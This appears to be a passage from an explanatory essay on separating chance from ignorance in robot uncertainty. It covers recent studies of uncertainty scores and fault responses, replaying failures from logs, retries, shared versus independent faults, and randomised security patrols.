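The split can still tell a robot when to ask for help. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, studied a neural network that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own position into movements. They scored each new situation by how far it lay from the network's training examples. With a single example at distance *d*, the score is roughly

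1 − e^(−*d*²/ℓ²),

where ℓ sets the scale. It is close to 0 for the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at twice that distance. Calculating the score doesn't require the result of any attempt at the task.

In a simulator, the network started with demonstrations of only three of ten household tasks, then requested five more demonstrations in each of 15 rounds. Its final success rate was 65.7 per cent when it used one version of the score to choose its requests, compared with 54.7 per cent when it chose them at random. But unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous. Mild noise in the camera images raised some of the scores without any observed loss of success.

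Keller and colleagues also measured how much success varied when the network started from the same position. After ten rounds of random requests, 44 per cent of the variance lay between repeat runs with different random seeds. More demonstrations of the starting position wouldn't tell the network how a particular run would end. But these runs took place inside a computer, so the variation was presumably only apparent chance, and someone with the seeds could have reproduced them.

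A controller may also need to identify which part of a robot is causing trouble. In *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to lift a cube while its sensors were noisy, the cube was twice as heavy as usual, or both. When one alarm detected unusual sensor readings, the controller averaged five fresh readings. When another detected that the arm's movements differed from a model's predictions, the controller made the movements 30 per cent weaker. For comparison, a combined version applied both responses whenever either alarm went off.

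| Disturbance | No response | Combined response | Separate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Noisy sensors | 63.8% | 80.6% | 94.2% |
| Heavy cube | 72.4% | 70.1% | 84.2% |
| Both | 44.6% | 59.4% | 80.4% |

With the heavy cube, the combined response was worse than doing nothing, because it also corrected readings that were already accurate. The results support matching the response to the fault, but the test was easier than real use because the simulator produced all five readings from the same frozen instant, which a moving robot can't do. Kumar and colleagues call the sensor noise aleatoric, yet averaging five readings cuts its variance to a fifth. This uncertainty could therefore be reduced, though the right way to do it was to take more readings of the present moment rather than retrain the model.

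### When more data cannot help

Even uncertainty that comes purely from ignorance may not shrink with more data. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an example in which all the training observations come from one place and the question is about another. A delivery robot that has driven only on carpet and is about to cross ice would be a similar case. Its wheels either grip on ice or they don't, and its engineer considers both equally likely. A million more hours on carpet would leave her with the same one bit of uncertainty, but a single test on ice would remove it.

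If one stretch of floor in 10,000 is icy, ordinary driving will eventually provide the missing data about ice. But after 10,000 randomly chosen stretches, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the robot has never encountered any. Young also shows that comparing the predictions of several trained networks may not reveal that this data is missing. Depending on how engineers train the networks, their predictions can match almost perfectly while the real uncertainty remains.

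*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty can be called reducible only relative to a stated resource, so an engineer should ask what a new sensor, test or computer would let her find out. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that this two-way split is too simple for the many things researchers use it to describe. It starts from a decision and the losses that could follow. On this approach, a sensor that lets engineers predict a robot's path to the millimetre is of little use if the corridor is three metres wide and the robot would steer the same way without it.

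Genuine chance limits control in a way that ignorance doesn't. In the corridor example, each bump *w* pushes the robot up to 1 centimetre off course. If a camera could measure the bump in advance, the controller could steer by −2*x* − *w* and keep the robot exactly in the middle. But if a Geiger tube determined each bump at the last moment, then on the usual reading of quantum physics, no sensor could supply *w* in time. The engineer would do better to spend her money on stronger motors or a wider corridor than on sensors.

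Even if the engineer learns that a disturbance follows a rule, a better sensor may not be worth buying. The rule may depend on microscopic details of the floor or, like the doubling map, be so sensitive to small errors that better measurements don't help much. Then she has to treat the disturbance as chance, although she can reconsider when instruments improve.

### Replaying a failure

Suppose a robot drops a cup once in several thousand attempts. If the engineer has recorded the sensor readings, the random seed and the order of the calculations, she can rerun the program on that data and get the same commands. She can then pause at any step to look for the mistake.

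Engineers can also replay the failures of a robot that takes its random numbers from a Geiger tube, as long as the robot records the numbers. Recording a thousand eight-byte numbers a second would add about 29 megabytes an hour to the log, whereas a pseudorandom generator's 128-bit seed takes 16 bytes. The recording matters more than the source, since engineers can't replay the failures of a deterministic robot that keeps no log.

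Replaying also helps the engineer test causes. Keller and colleagues ran their simulated robot with and without a disturbance, such as a push to the arm, using the same seed and the same random numbers for its movements. Any difference between the two runs should come from the disturbance. The comparison is less exact on a real table because nobody can put everything back exactly where it was. The engineer can use the log to reproduce what the program did with its recorded inputs, but if she changes the program, the robot may move differently, and its camera would then have captured images that aren't in the log.

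### Trying again

A robot that fails by chance can often succeed by repeating the same action. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1, three attempts will all fail only once in 1,000 cases on average. But if a rule makes the robot fail from a certain state, the robot will fail every time it returns to exactly that state with the same inputs.

The engineer may not know which case she faces. Suppose she considers two explanations equally likely, a fault that always recurs in this position and a fault that occurs by chance one time in ten. After one failure, the recurring fault is ten times as likely as the chance one, and after two it is a hundred times as likely. At that point, the robot should probably change something instead of trying the same action again.

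A robot that has failed to pick up a cup could move back a centimetre, approach the cup from the other side or use a new random seed. The chaotic legs of Steingrube and colleagues' robot did something similar, while its regular gait kept repeating the movement that had failed. A pseudo-random source is enough, provided that the robot doesn't restart it from the same seed before each attempt. A robot that resets everything after a failure can keep repeating the same failed movement, even though its program contains a randomised choice.

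When repeat runs vary a lot, one failure also gives little information about the starting position. Keller and colleagues ranked starting positions by how much better a stronger network had done from each in a single run, then used the ranking to choose which positions to hand over to that network. On other runs from the same positions, this ranking improved on random choice by only 27 per cent as much as a perfect ranking would have.

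### A hundred identical robots

Suppose a warehouse has 100 identical robots, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing today. One possible cause is a shared programming error, triggered by a condition that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting all of them today. Another is a part that fails by chance in each robot independently.

| | Shared fault | Independent faults |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
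| Chance of at least one failure | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 0.1% | 10^(−298)% |

For independent faults, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 0.095. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but the engineer should prepare for them differently. If the warehouse needs 90 working robots, ten spares protect it almost completely from independent faults, because the chance of losing 11 or more in a day is about 10^(−19). The spares are useless against the shared fault because they fail too. She would do better to run different software on some robots, or to try each update on a few first.

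An engineer can't tell whether robots will fail together just from knowing whether the cause is deterministic or random. A hundred pseudo-random generators with different secret seeds can cause failures that look independent, while one Geiger tube that sends the same signal to every robot can make them all fail together. The engineer therefore needs to find out what the robots have in common. A shared rule is an important warning sign because identical robots with identical inputs do the same thing.

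Ignorance can also make physically independent failures statistically dependent, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen pointed out. Suppose the engineer believes there is a 90 per cent chance that a new part never fails and a 10 per cent chance that it fails in one robot in 100. The average rate is again 1 in 1,000. But once one robot fails, she knows the part is bad, and her estimate for each of the others rises to 1 in 100. The chance that two or more of the 100 robots fail is 2.6 per cent, compared with 0.46 per cent if she knew the rate was 1 in 1,000.

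Treating an uncertain rate as a known one can therefore be dangerous. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, warn that engineers still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty. They consider a structure whose strength averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and whose load averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow bell curves, the structure fails with probability 0.27 per cent. If its true average strength were 45, the probability would be about 1 per cent. Testing more samples of the material could correct the estimate without making the material any stronger.

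### Patrols that an opponent can't foresee

A security robot can benefit from being unpredictable. Suppose it guards one of two doors each night and an intruder tries one of them. If the robot alternates between the doors, an intruder who has watched it for a few nights will pick the unguarded one. If it chooses by flipping a fair coin, it catches him half the time, however long he has watched.

The robot's best odds are uneven when one door protects more valuable goods than the other. Suppose door A leads to goods worth 3 and door B to goods worth 1, and the robot guards A with probability *p* and B otherwise. The intruder expects to gain 3(1 − *p*) at A and *p* at B. At *p* = 3/4, he expects 3/4 at either door. With any other *p*, he can expect more by choosing the better door. If the robot tosses a fair coin, for example, he can expect 1.5 at A.

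A pseudo-random generator is enough if the intruder can't predict its next choice. But suppose he knows the program and there are only 10,000 possible seeds. If the robot guards each door half the time, he can watch for 20 nights and compare its choices with those that each seed would produce. There are about a million possible sequences of 20 choices, roughly 100 times the number of seeds, so the chance that at least one wrong seed also fits is about 1 per cent. He can then probably predict where the robot will go every night. As with the poker site's shuffle, a long secret seed would prevent this search.

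Genuine chance also prevents an opponent who steals the program and its current state from learning the robot's later choices, unless the robot has already drawn and stored them. The patrol's security, like that of the encrypted messages Dennett discussed, depends on what the opponent can find out before he has to act.

### Random choices for a robot without memory

Some robots need randomness even when they have no opponent. One example is a robot version of the absent-minded driver that McGregor and colleagues discussed. The robot has to turn at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether it has passed the first. Its best strategy is to toss a coin at each junction to decide whether to turn, which succeeds one time in four.

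The robot needs a fresh toss at each junction. If it tosses once before it sets off and follows the result at both junctions, it either turns too early or never turns, so it always fails. With more junctions, it should turn less often. Suppose there are three junctions and it must turn at the third. If it turns with probability *p* at each junction, the probability that it goes straight on twice and then turns is *p*(1 − *p*)². The best value of *p* is 1/3, and the robot then succeeds 4 times in 27, or about 15 per cent.

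Unlike genuine chance, a pseudo-random generator can improve on these figures. With two junctions, the engineer can look for a seed whose first two outputs are "straight on" and "turn". If the robot starts every trip with that seed, it will succeed every time. This works only because the generator's changing state is a form of memory, so she might as well use that memory to count junctions.
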